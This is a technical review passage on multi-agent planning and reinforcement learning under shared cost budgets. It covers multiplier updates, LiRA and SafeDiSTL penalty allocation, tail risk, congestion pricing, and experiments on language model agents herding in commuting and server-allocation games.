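Choudhury and colleagues also tested one way to get the information RECON's monitor needs. A simulated person approved or disapproved of combinations of actions, and a model learned to predict the penalty from those judgments. In the box task, asking about random combinations worked almost as well as perfect knowledge, given enough questions. Asking only about what the robots were already likely to do gave less reliable results, because the model learned little about other behaviour. A monitor trained only on the robots' current behaviour would have the same gap, which would matter when RECON gives them a reason to act differently.

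The RECON team has since turned to the question of when the task should come first. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) treats the risk of side effects as one context among several, each with its own order of priorities, and lists contexts that change over time as an open problem. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026) covers robots that do not know which order applies. For example, underwater robots should put protecting coral above speed in a coral zone, but put stability and energy first in strong eddies. To tell the two apart, several robots may have to form a ring around a crevice and take measurements together. Once they know the context, they plan routes that avoid collisions and follow the right order. In a coral zone, a robot could then take a longer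 route to avoid damage, which a strict task-first rule would never allow.

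## Learning agents that share one cost budget

RECON calculates each robot's penalty from plans made before the robots move, but it does not bring the total down to a chosen number. When agents learn by trial and error, a program can instead raise or lower the penalty between rounds of practice until the agents' total cost fits a budget.

### The constrained problem and the multiplier update

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. One complete run of the task is an episode. Here each of N agents has its own reward, and all of them add to a common cost, such as the electricity a district draws above its limit. Write Jᵢ for agent i's expected reward over an episode and C for the expected total cost. Each agent tries to make Jᵢ large, subject to

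C ≤ d

where d is the budget. "Expected" means averaged over everything that can differ between episodes, including chance in the agents' own choices.

Problems of this kind are common. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys them, with examples such as electric cars that charge from one local network, advertisements paid for from one fund, and machines that share a maintenance budget. In its terms, a limit is hard if it must hold every time and soft if, like C ≤ d, it only has to hold in expectation.

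The usual method makes every agent subtract λ points for each unit of the common cost, so agent i trains to maximise Jᵢ − λC. This is the penalised objective U = u − μR with one price for all the agents, and the price moves. After each round of training, a program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

λ rises when the total cost is over the budget and falls when it is under, each time by the difference multiplied by a step size β. It cannot go below zero, because a negative λ would reward agents for causing the cost.

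The rule needs only the total. Nobody has to work out which agent caused what, as RECON's monitor must.

### Equal quotas compared with a common price

Suppose agents A and B each add 10 units to a shared cost and the budget is 15, so together they must cut 5 units. A loses y² points by cutting y units, and B loses 4y² points by cutting the same amount.

With equal quotas of 7.5, each agent cuts 2.5 units. A loses 2.5² = 6.25 and B loses 4 × 2.5² = 25, for a total loss of 31.25.

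Under a common price λ, each agent keeps cutting until the loss from cutting slightly more equals the penalty it would avoid. After an agent has cut y units, that loss is 2y per unit for A and 8y per unit for B. At λ = 8, A cuts 4 units and B cuts 1, for a total loss of 16 + 4 = 20. Any other division of the 5 units would give a larger total loss, because one agent would be making a cut that the other could have made at a smaller loss.

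The multiplier update finds this value of λ without information about the agents' costs. In the table, λ starts at 0, β is 0.8, and both agents are assumed to adjust fully in each round.

| Round | λ | A cuts | B cuts | Total cost | Over budget by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 16.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 15.625 | 0.625 |

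The agents exceed the budget in every round, although the excess halves each time. Enforced quotas would have kept them within it from the start.

Quotas also waste little if the agents holding them are alike. Vora, Shomorony and Ornik (2024), in *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs*, divide a fixed number of repairs among up to 1,000 simulated industrial robots. Because the problem is too large to solve as a whole, they split the robots into groups and give each group a quota in proportion to its size. To make the quotas fair, they give every group a similar mix of robots that wear out quickly and robots that wear out slowly. With 100 robots and 30 repair technicians, the team ran for an average of 80.8 steps before any robot failed, compared with 37.7 when the groups were random. With 1,000 robots and 300 technicians, the advantage was smaller,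 at 35.0 steps compared with 32.6.

### LiRA gives each agent its own share of the penalty

Two delivery robots approach a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package and one on its way to collect a package. Either could give way, but a delay costs the loaded robot more. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, use this case to argue that a shared penalty should not always weigh on every agent equally. Their method, LiRA (Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation), gives agent i a share ρᵢ of the penalty. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. At each step, agent i trains on

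rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

where rᵢ is its own reward at that step and c is the common cost. The factor N is there so that equal shares of 1/N give back the ordinary price λ. The multiplier still follows the total cost, by the same update as before.

An agent with a share of 0.4 is penalized more heavily than average for the common cost, so it tends to cause less of it. Its share does not entitle it to 40% of the budget.

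Agents A and B show what changing the shares does once λ has settled.

| Share for A | Share for B | λ | A cuts | B cuts | Total cut | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 31.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5 | 22.5 |

The points lost vary between rows, but the total cut is always 5 because λ adjusts to compensate for the shares. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure success by welfare, the weighted sum of the agents' rewards before any penalty. The theorem requires that each agent's reward is concave in its own choices (roughly, that each further step in one direction gains it less), that the common cost is convex, and that a further condition rules out multiple equilibria. Each set of shares then leads to one equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own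 behaviour while staying within the limit. For any limit that binds, the total cost stays exactly at the budget as the shares change, but welfare can rise or fall.

The theorem does not give the best shares, and it describes agents that have finished learning. LiRA has to choose shares while they are still learning, so it tries them out in short rehearsals:

1. Save the whole state of training, including the policies and the multiplier.
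2. Run M independent continuations from that state, each lasting q updates, under the current shares.
3. Measure welfare at the end of each continuation on fresh episodes, and estimate how it would change if each agent's share were slightly larger or smaller.
4. Move the shares a small step in the direction that raises welfare.
5. Discard the continuations, return to the saved state and train for u real updates under the new shares. Then repeat.

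Each rehearsal needs at least two updates because the shares affect learning in two ways. They change what an agent learns from a batch of experience, and the changed policy then collects different experience. The first batch comes from the old policy, so the change in experience affects learning only from the second update on.

The rehearsals add a lot of computation. In one experiment, LiRA ran 16 rehearsal updates for every 10 actual updates, and in another, 40 for every 5.

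### When unequal shares can beat one price

Equal shares were the best choice for A and B, and this holds more generally. If each agent's cuts harm only that agent, welfare counts everyone equally and the problem is convex, then applying the same penalty rate to every agent already puts the cuts where they reduce welfare least. The appendix to *Who Bears the Burden?* gives an example in which the agents want different things, but equal shares are still optimal when the agents have equal weights in welfare. If one of two agents has twice the other's weight, it should bear a third of the penalty and the other two thirds. But Cao and colleagues gave every agent a weight of 1 in all their experiments, so unequal weights cannot explain any gain in those experiments.

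Giving every agent the same λ can fail when agents affect each other's rewards. Suppose each unit that A cuts takes 10 points from B, perhaps because B depends on A's output. A ignores B's loss, so at λ = 8 the agents still cut 4 and 1, for a total loss of 16 + 4 + 40 = 60. Cuts of 3 and 2 would lose only 9 + 16 + 30 = 55. LiRA could produce these cuts by assigning about 27% of the penalty to A and 73% to B. Cao and colleagues work through a case with two agents and two limits, in which one agent should bear three quarters of the penalty for one limit and a quarter for the other. Welfare is then −0.375, compared with −0.5 for the best shares that are the same for both limits.

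The corridor is a different kind of exception because the problem is not convex. If each robot gives way halfway, neither gets through. Penalizing both equally may leave both waiting, while giving them unequal shares of the budget can break the tie. Cao and colleagues used the corridor only as an illustration, not in their experiments.

Unequal shares may also help while agents are still learning. A partly trained agent may cause a cost from which it gains nothing, and a heavier penalty then corrects that mistake without making the agent give up anything useful to it.

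### Results on four tasks

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. In CityLearn, three buildings earn reward for keeping comfortable temperatures, and the shared cost is the district's electricity use above a cap, summed over 719 steps. In MABIM, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with limits on the cost of rejected orders on two links between warehouses and stores. In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource, and in MetaDrive, four agents drive cars under a limit on safety events.

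The comparison methods were equal shares and separate multipliers, in which each agent has its own λ but every λ responds to the same total. In CityLearn, the multipliers started at the same value and received the same feedback, so they stayed equal and the results exactly matched those of equal shares.

The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds, or six for MetaDrive.

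| Task | Measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 buildings | Welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| 3 buildings | Electricity above the cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| 400 inventory agents | Welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| 400 inventory agents | Rejection cost, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
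| 400 inventory agents | Rejection cost, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| 7 harvesters | Welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| 7 harvesters | Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| 4 drivers | Welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| 4 drivers | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

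LiRA had the highest mean welfare in every task. How much of this came from dividing a scarce budget better is less clear.

The buildings match the theorem most closely, since the mean cost barely changed and stayed just under budget while welfare improved by 14%. Cao and colleagues traced the gain in one matched pair of episodes. Under equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 was too warm for 318. LiRA gave Buildings 1 and 2 shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and Building 3 a share of 0.218. All three then cooled less. Building 1 gained 4,430 points of comfort reward, Building 2 gained 480 and Building 3 lost 30.

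A building that is too cold would gain by cooling less even without a penalty. A fully trained agent should have learned this from its own reward, which suggests that LiRA was mostly making up for unfinished learning. Training was short, with 300 real updates on 12 steps each, which together are about five times the length of one test episode. With longer training, equal shares might catch up with LiRA.

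The result also depends on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations on the same three seeds, changing the length or number of rehearsals, or how fast the shares moved. All six went over budget on average, and three gave lower welfare than equal shares.

On the inventory task, none of the methods kept the first rejection cost within its budget. LiRA reduced the excess from 5.7% to 4.7% and raised welfare by less than 1%.

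The harvesters used only about half their budget under every method. When the total stays that far below d, the update drives λ towards zero, so there is almost no penalty to divide into shares. Cao and colleagues describe LiRA's gain here as better use of the spare allowance, but the gain is weak evidence about how to divide a budget that actually constrains the agents.

Among the drivers, only LiRA had a mean event rate within the limit. The welfare differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so six runs are too few to be sure of the ranking.

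### SafeDiSTL charges agents by their influence

LiRA gives each agent one fixed share for all situations, although an agent's part in a problem can change from moment to moment. For example, when three robots are pushing a large package past an obstacle and are about to hit it, a small change of direction by one robot may matter far more than anything the others do. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) instead splits the common cost at every step according to each agent's influence.

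The method starts with a formal statement of the shared requirement, such as "the package never touches an obstacle", and a measure of how far the team is from breaking it. The cost of an episode is its worst violation, so the team incurs a new cost only when a violation exceeds the worst so far. If the package overlaps the forbidden zone by 2, 5, 3 and 6 centimetres over four steps, the costs are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 6, the worst violation.

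SafeDiSTL then divides each increase. Let zᵢ be how strongly a small change in agent i's action at that step would affect the safety margin over the whole episode, as calculated through the simulator. If the cost rises by Δc, agent i's charge is

N × Δc × zᵢ / (z₁ + … + zₙ)

If the rise is 3 and the three robots have influences of 4, 1 and 1, they receive charges of 6, 1.5 and 1.5. These charges average 3, so the split preserves the team's cost.

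The robots have local charges but no separate local budgets, and a single multiplier tracks the team's total cost. They also all earn the same task reward, so there is no need to decide whose reward to sacrifice, which is what LiRA is meant to do.

Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six seeds. The next table shows how often a team reached its goal without breaking the shared requirement. In the navigation task, four agents had to stay within communication range of one another on the way to their destination. The established methods give every agent the same cost signal. The equal-split column shows the best result from four versions of SafeDiSTL that omit the weighting by influence.

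| Task | No constraint | Better of two established methods | Best equal split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, 1 obstacle | 8.8% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Package, 2 obstacles | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Package, 3 obstacles | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 32.8% | 12.0% | 43.9% |

The comparison with equal splits is the most informative because those versions had the same kind of learner. In the one-obstacle task, they often kept the package clear of the obstacle but hardly ever delivered it. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL scored higher but had more violations. It met the requirement in 17.4% of episodes, while the equal split that did best on deliveries met it in 70.8% but completed almost no deliveries.

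Charging by influence did not help in a third task, where six city regions controlled how much traffic they sent through a shared centre. Compared with agents that had no limit, SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips, and the centre was over its limit for 0.3% as long. The better established method completed 47.6% as many trips. But one of the equal splits completed 78.6% as many, with the centre over its limit for 0.5% as long.

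Another weakness of the influence measure, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that it ignores direction. A robot steering the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a charge as one pushing it into the obstacle.

### What a budget met on average does not guarantee

Suppose the step size for agents A and B is 3.2 instead of 0.8. The multiplier λ jumps from 0 to 16, and the agents cut 10 units of cost instead of the 5 needed to meet the budget. λ then drops back to 0, and they cut nothing. The total cost alternates between 20 and 10, so its average is exactly the budget of 15, but the agents exceed the budget by 5 units in every other round.

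The standard guarantees for multipliers permit this kind of behaviour. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) study a mobile phone network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user has a budget for switches between stations. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected excess over budget, averaged over K training episodes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as much training halves the bound. The proof does not require the policies to converge, and it puts no limit on the excess in any single episode.

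Even a policy that has settled can meet its budget on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 25 per episode that causes no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The mean is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, with one agent at a time. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on average. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget across all episodes, but one algorithm stayed within it, with a mean cost of 19, even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

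In the navigation task studied most closely, tightening the constraint cut the agent's reward to almost nothing before its worst episodes came within budget. In some simulated running tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget with little loss of reward.

A group of agents can produce such a tail when a shared trigger makes them all act at once. If such days are rare, the daily average can stay under budget. When it does, the update lowers the multiplier towards zero, so there is hardly any penalty left when the trigger comes.

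LiRA's averages over training runs have the same limitation. The three CityLearn runs had a mean cost of 28.73 kWh and a standard deviation of 7.48, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 28.76 by more than 4 kWh. By similar arithmetic, at least one of the six MetaDrive runs had more than the permitted one event per 1,000 steps.

In LiRA and SafeDiSTL, the multiplier acts only through the signal that agents learn from, so it has no effect once training ends and their policies are fixed. If a fourth building then joined the district or the summer were unusually hot, the total could rise without the multiplier correcting it. Continued learning would help with slow changes, but not with every kind. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that when limits change adversarially, no algorithm can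 keep both lost reward and budget violations low in the long run.

De Nijs and colleagues give cases where a limit on the average is good enough. A brief overload on a power grid only warms the equipment, and an advertiser who runs many campaigns can offset a small overspend in one with an underspend in another. Neither reason applies to irreversible harm.

One improvement, tested by Jeong and colleagues, is to update the price within an episode. The price rises at each time step in which an agent uses more than its steady allowance, and falls when the agent uses less. But the price starts each episode at zero, so it can rise too late. For example, a base station might be allowed to be active half the time and gain 20 points from each active step. If it considers only the current step, it stays on until the price reaches 20. The price rises by 0.5 per step, so this takes 40 steps, during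 which the station uses twice its allowance.

Neither kind of penalty guarantees that a given episode stays within budget, so Jeong and colleagues also restrict what the agents can do after training. A base station without enough energy left for another step must switch off, and a user with no station changes left must stay with the same station. Jeong and colleagues prove that these restrictions keep every episode within budget, whatever the agents have learned. The restrictions are off during training so that the agents can exceed the budget and learn from the penalty.

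## Language model agents charged by how crowded a resource is

A multiplier shared by learning agents usually sets the same charge for a whole round of training, however busy the resource is. A load-dependent charge changes with the load and needs no training. A language model agent can read the current charge in its instructions and decide whether to use the resource.

### Marginal harm and equal shares

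Suppose a resource can take a load of 100 units without harm, and beyond that the harm is (load − 100)². At a load of 110, the harm is 100. One more unit would raise the harm to 121 and one fewer would lower it to 81, so each unit changes it by about 20. At a load of 90, adding or removing one unit doesn't change the harm, which stays at zero.

Marginal harm is the harm that one more unit adds, here 2 × (load − 100) once the load passes 100. A rule associated with the economist Arthur Pigou sets the charge at this amount. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) describes the rule for traffic, where each traveller pays the marginal cost they impose on everyone else. An alternative is to divide the total harm equally among the units in use. At a load of 110, that charge would be 100/110, or about 0.91 per unit.

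The two rules lead to very different loads. Suppose each unit is worth 5 points to the agent that uses it, and agents keep joining until the charge reaches 5.

| | Charge equals marginal harm | Charge equals an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Load at which agents stop joining | 102.5 | 125 |
| Harm | 6.25 | 625 |
| Total charges | 512.5 | 625 |
| Value to the agents minus harm | 506.25 | 0 |

When each agent is charged an equal share of the harm, agents keep joining until the harm cancels out everything the resource is worth to them. The charges cover the harm exactly, but the last agent to join is charged 5 for a unit that adds about 50 in harm.

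Marginal charges avoid this, and they collect far more than the harm done. At a load of 110, every unit pays 20 as if it were the last to arrive, which brings in 2,200 against a harm of 100. If the charge is only a number of points in the agents' objectives, the surplus does not matter. If it is money, whoever keeps it earns more when the resource is crowded, which is a poor incentive for a budget holder. A ledger that recorded these charges as harm would also use up an impact budget 22 times too fast. (With the logarithmic penalty for blocked corridors, where each extra robot adds less, marginal charges would fall short of the total.)

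Cities rarely charge the exact marginal cost, because tolls that change every minute are largely impractical. Such pricing is easier in software. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how commercial model services already approximate congestion pricing by discounting work that can wait and pricing reserved capacity separately. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) calculates the price of a language model query as the ordinary fee plus the cost of delaying other jobs. Once those prices are fixed, the cheapest route for each type of job can be found independently of the others. This independence is the main attraction of load-dependent charges, but it requires prices to stay fixed while everyone responds to them.

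### A test of pricing against caps

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared congestion pricing with several kinds of cap. Four language model agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks and made a single request. If the requests exceeded 100 units in total, each agent received capacity in proportion to its request, so an agent that asked for too much took capacity from the others. The models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, all well behind the best models of late 2026. In some runs each agent was told to maximise the payoff of whoever it worked for, and in others to maximise the total welfare of the system.

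The test had five conditions, the first with no cap. In the hidden-cap condition, a program limited every request to 30 units without telling the agents the number. In the visible-cap condition, the agents knew the number. The fourth condition added a norm to the visible cap, a short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and ask only for what the task needed. The fifth used congestion pricing. X gives no formula for the price, so it is unclear whether agents were charged for their marginal harm, an equal share or something else.

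The table shows results for GPT-4.1 Mini when told to maximise total welfare. Efficiency is higher when capacity goes where it is worth more, and over-claiming measures how far requests exceeded real needs.

| Condition | Efficiency | Over-claiming |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap plus norm | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

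Pricing had the highest efficiency, but the hidden cap came within 0.01 of it and allowed less over-claiming. X calls these comparisons descriptive and post-hoc because the pattern was noticed after the main analysis and involves only one of the four models. The comparisons justify a proper test of pricing but are too weak to rank it above a simple cap.

The over-claiming that pricing reduced came largely from the instructions. When each agent looked after its own side, the same model reached an efficiency of 0.997 with no cap and did not over-claim. When the goal was total welfare, some agents reasoned that they should request enough for the whole system's demand, and the proportional rule worked badly once several did so.

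X had planned the comparison between the hidden and visible caps in advance, so its result is firmer. When the cap became visible, requests for exactly 30 units among agents that needed fewer rose from 2 to 16 in 256 under the welfare goal, and from none to 7 under the self-interested goal. The norm brought both to zero. A published quota can therefore become a target for some agents, which would waste part of a shared budget.

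Each agent made only one request, so the experiment could not show how agents react to a price that their own earlier choices have changed.

### Similar agents leave together and return together

Suppose 150 identical agents each want one unit of the resource, worth 5 points to them, and the charge depends on the load in the previous round. If all 150 use it, the marginal charge rises to 100 and they all withdraw. With no load, the charge falls to zero and they all return. The average load is 75, well below the limit, but the agents still cause 50² = 2,500 points of harm every other round. A charge works by separating agents that value the resource highly from those that value it less. Because these agents all value it equally, they all start or stop using it when the charge crosses 5 points.

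*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, September 2026) reported much the same behaviour in a commuting game. Each of two identical roads takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on it, so the travel time acts as a charge that rises with load. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The main experiment used 50 agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The agents chose roads for 60 rounds, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. Every agent received its own road choices and travel times from the past five days, and most conditions added a daily report sent to all the agents.

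| Daily report | Average trip, minutes | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost every agent changes roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 | Swings between the roads that shrink over time |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 | About 96% of agents stay on one road |

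If the agents had flipped coins, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. In one run without a report, the commuters split 29 to 21 on the second day. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road and 2 on the other. Their own slow trips were enough to make the agents move together, without any communication or common load figure.

The warning caused a different failure. Most agents apparently expected the others to follow the tip, so they avoided the recommended road, which stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched roads. None of the ten populations had left this state by round 100.

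A toll might not have helped. By the standard result, a fee of f × ℓ′(f) leads self-interested drivers to the best overall flow, where f is the load on a road at that flow and ℓ′(f) is how fast the delay rises with load. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) extends this result to roads with a paid fast lane. In the commuting game, the fee would be worth 40 minutes on both roads, so it would not change the choice between them. A fee based on the actual load would be worth about 75 minutes on the crowded road and 5 on the empty one. That would double the difference between the roads, but the agents were already passing up a saving of 69 minutes.

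The effect varied a lot between models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes to the average trip, and neither model settled on one road. Better models did not always behave better in a crowd. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini avoided the worst outcome, and its trips took 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning at its default setting, got stuck on one road even with the tip alone, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

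Publishing accurate information is not enough either. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) kept the model and starting conditions fixed and changed only the description of the shared state. The agents' responses differed even between two charts that carried the same information. Anyone who publishes a load figure for agents should therefore test its wording on a whole group of them.

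### People take the road that agents avoid

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Half the groups saw travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, while GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes. People's habits varied much more than the agents' did, from almost always following the report to almost always doing the opposite, and this variety may have kept the roads balanced.

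Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups, where GPT agents took 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 places. All of these groups saw the tip and the warning.

| Agents among 20 commuters | Average trip, minutes | People's trips | Agents' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

With 15 agents, people chose the recommended road 91% of the time and had it nearly to themselves, although they hadn't been told how many agents were in their group. At the end, they guessed on average that agents made up 69% of the group, close to the true 75%, but people in the groups with only five agents guessed 63% when the true share was 25%. People's choices made the roads less unbalanced. The average trip for the whole group took 71 minutes, but the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's. If customers bear their agents' costs, a charge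 that depends on load could fall mostly on those who delegated the decision. Ezaki and colleagues raise a similar concern about delegation, and say that testing it would require comparisons with other messages and other ways of distributing them among the agents.

### A working server left idle

Agents that move together can also leave capacity unused. The same three researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, studied this problem in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026). They gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a good allocation would finish all 16 jobs in two rounds.

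When GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round, all 16 started at server A. The ten that A rejected then all went to server B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

Hiding the load can also cause agents to miss deadlines. In another version, server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but its status report lagged by two rounds and still showed no capacity. Agents who saw the request counts could sometimes tell that a job had succeeded at A. In one such comparison, groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 19.8% of their deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them.

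To study crowding separately from discovery, the researchers fixed the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained with one round to go, then showed every agent a record of a successful request at server A. The two servers could complete eight jobs together. If each agent had independently picked A with a probability of about 74%, the group would have completed an average of 7.40 jobs. All five models completed fewer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs, leaving B mostly idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88.

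Each agent had used correct information sensibly, but an agent that chose B while the others all chose A would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A. In a further test, Haiku still chose A every time when told that nine agents were competing. With only six jobs left, or with a second round to go, the crowding did no harm because A could handle all the work. Synchronised choices do harm when demand is close to the limit, which is also when a load-dependent charge is supposed to work.

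### Random delays

If agents wait for different lengths of time before they react, they no longer all arrive at once. Pandey and Singh met the problem while testing software that moves conversations to a backup model when the main service fails. As Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, describe it, 100 conversations switched at once to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. The rejected ones all waited exactly two seconds and tried again together, over and over, until the system crashed. The new rule makes each conversation wait

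min(30, 2ᵃ + r) seconds

where a is the number of retries so far and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits grow quickly and differ slightly between conversations.

Pandey and Singh call this fix necessary and sufficient, but they don't report comparing the two rules under the same conditions, and their final runs used a different backup service. After five retries, the formula stops adding randomness and every wait is exactly 30 seconds. The waits also came from ordinary retry code, so the episode provides little evidence about agents that decide for themselves when to return.

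*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice and adds a shared limit. It recommends capping retries as a fraction of all traffic, because a cap per task still allows too many retries when many tasks fail at once. It also warns that retrying an action with outside effects can carry it out twice. For example, an agent that retries a purchase after a timeout might buy the item again.

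Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market transaction, along with automatic pauses when too many agents act alike. The delays give people and other systems time to respond. But a delay of the same length for every agent doesn't spread out their transactions, so it helps only if somebody uses the time to intervene. None of the three studies by Ezaki and colleagues tested a random delay.

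### Different signals for different agents

The evidence for giving agents different signals is better. In the commuting game, the researchers gave some agents the tip with the warning and the rest only yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 minutes when five agents did, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. About 70% of agents with plain travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those with the warning. If 30% receive the warning, the share of all agents choosing that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. The right mixture depends on the model, so an operator would have to remeasure it whenever the model changed.

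A random number can also break the symmetry. In the server study, some groups of nine agents saw no number, some saw one shared number, and in others each agent had its own. The instructions did not say what the number was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
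| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The groups with shared numbers and the groups with different numbers used the same set of prompts and chose server A about equally often overall, so the gain came entirely from spreading the numbers within each group. The gain did not extend to Haiku, which still chose A every time, or to Luna, which chose A in all but four of 216 decisions.

Telling agents to act randomly is less reliable than giving them random numbers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The group did best when a third of them took part. The prompt included an identification code, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the code was less than a third of its largest possible value.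 When all four agents saw the same code, they made the same choice in 91% of groups with GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have matched in about a fifth of groups. The average participation rate hardly changed, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the problem.

Explicitly telling agents to choose at random, independently of the others, reduced agreement only to 61% and 69%. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. Across three models, agents took part exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 decisions. Distinct codes did not work when they began with the same timestamp. About 95% of agents then took part, because the shared leading digits put every code below the threshold.

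Even perfect randomness controls only the expected load. If each of the 150 agents in the earlier example goes ahead with a probability of 0.6, the load averages 90 but still exceeds 100 about 4% of the time. Lowering the probability makes this rarer but leaves more capacity unused.

### Reserving capacity in advance

With advance reservation, agents claim capacity before they use it, and a program refuses further claims once the capacity is gone. Even if all 150 agents react to the same signal at once, the first 100 to claim a place get one and the other 50 have to wait. This is a small-scale version of reserving part of a budget in a ledger.

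None of the three studies tested reservation. The closest test was in the server study, where agents were told to use B if their private number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 of the eight possible jobs. They fell short because the number of agents with low numbers varied from group to group, whereas a program that counted claims could have sent seven agents to A and two to B every time. A weaker rule applied only to the agents with low numbers and let the others choose. It raised Haiku's total from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of Luna's free agents also chose B.

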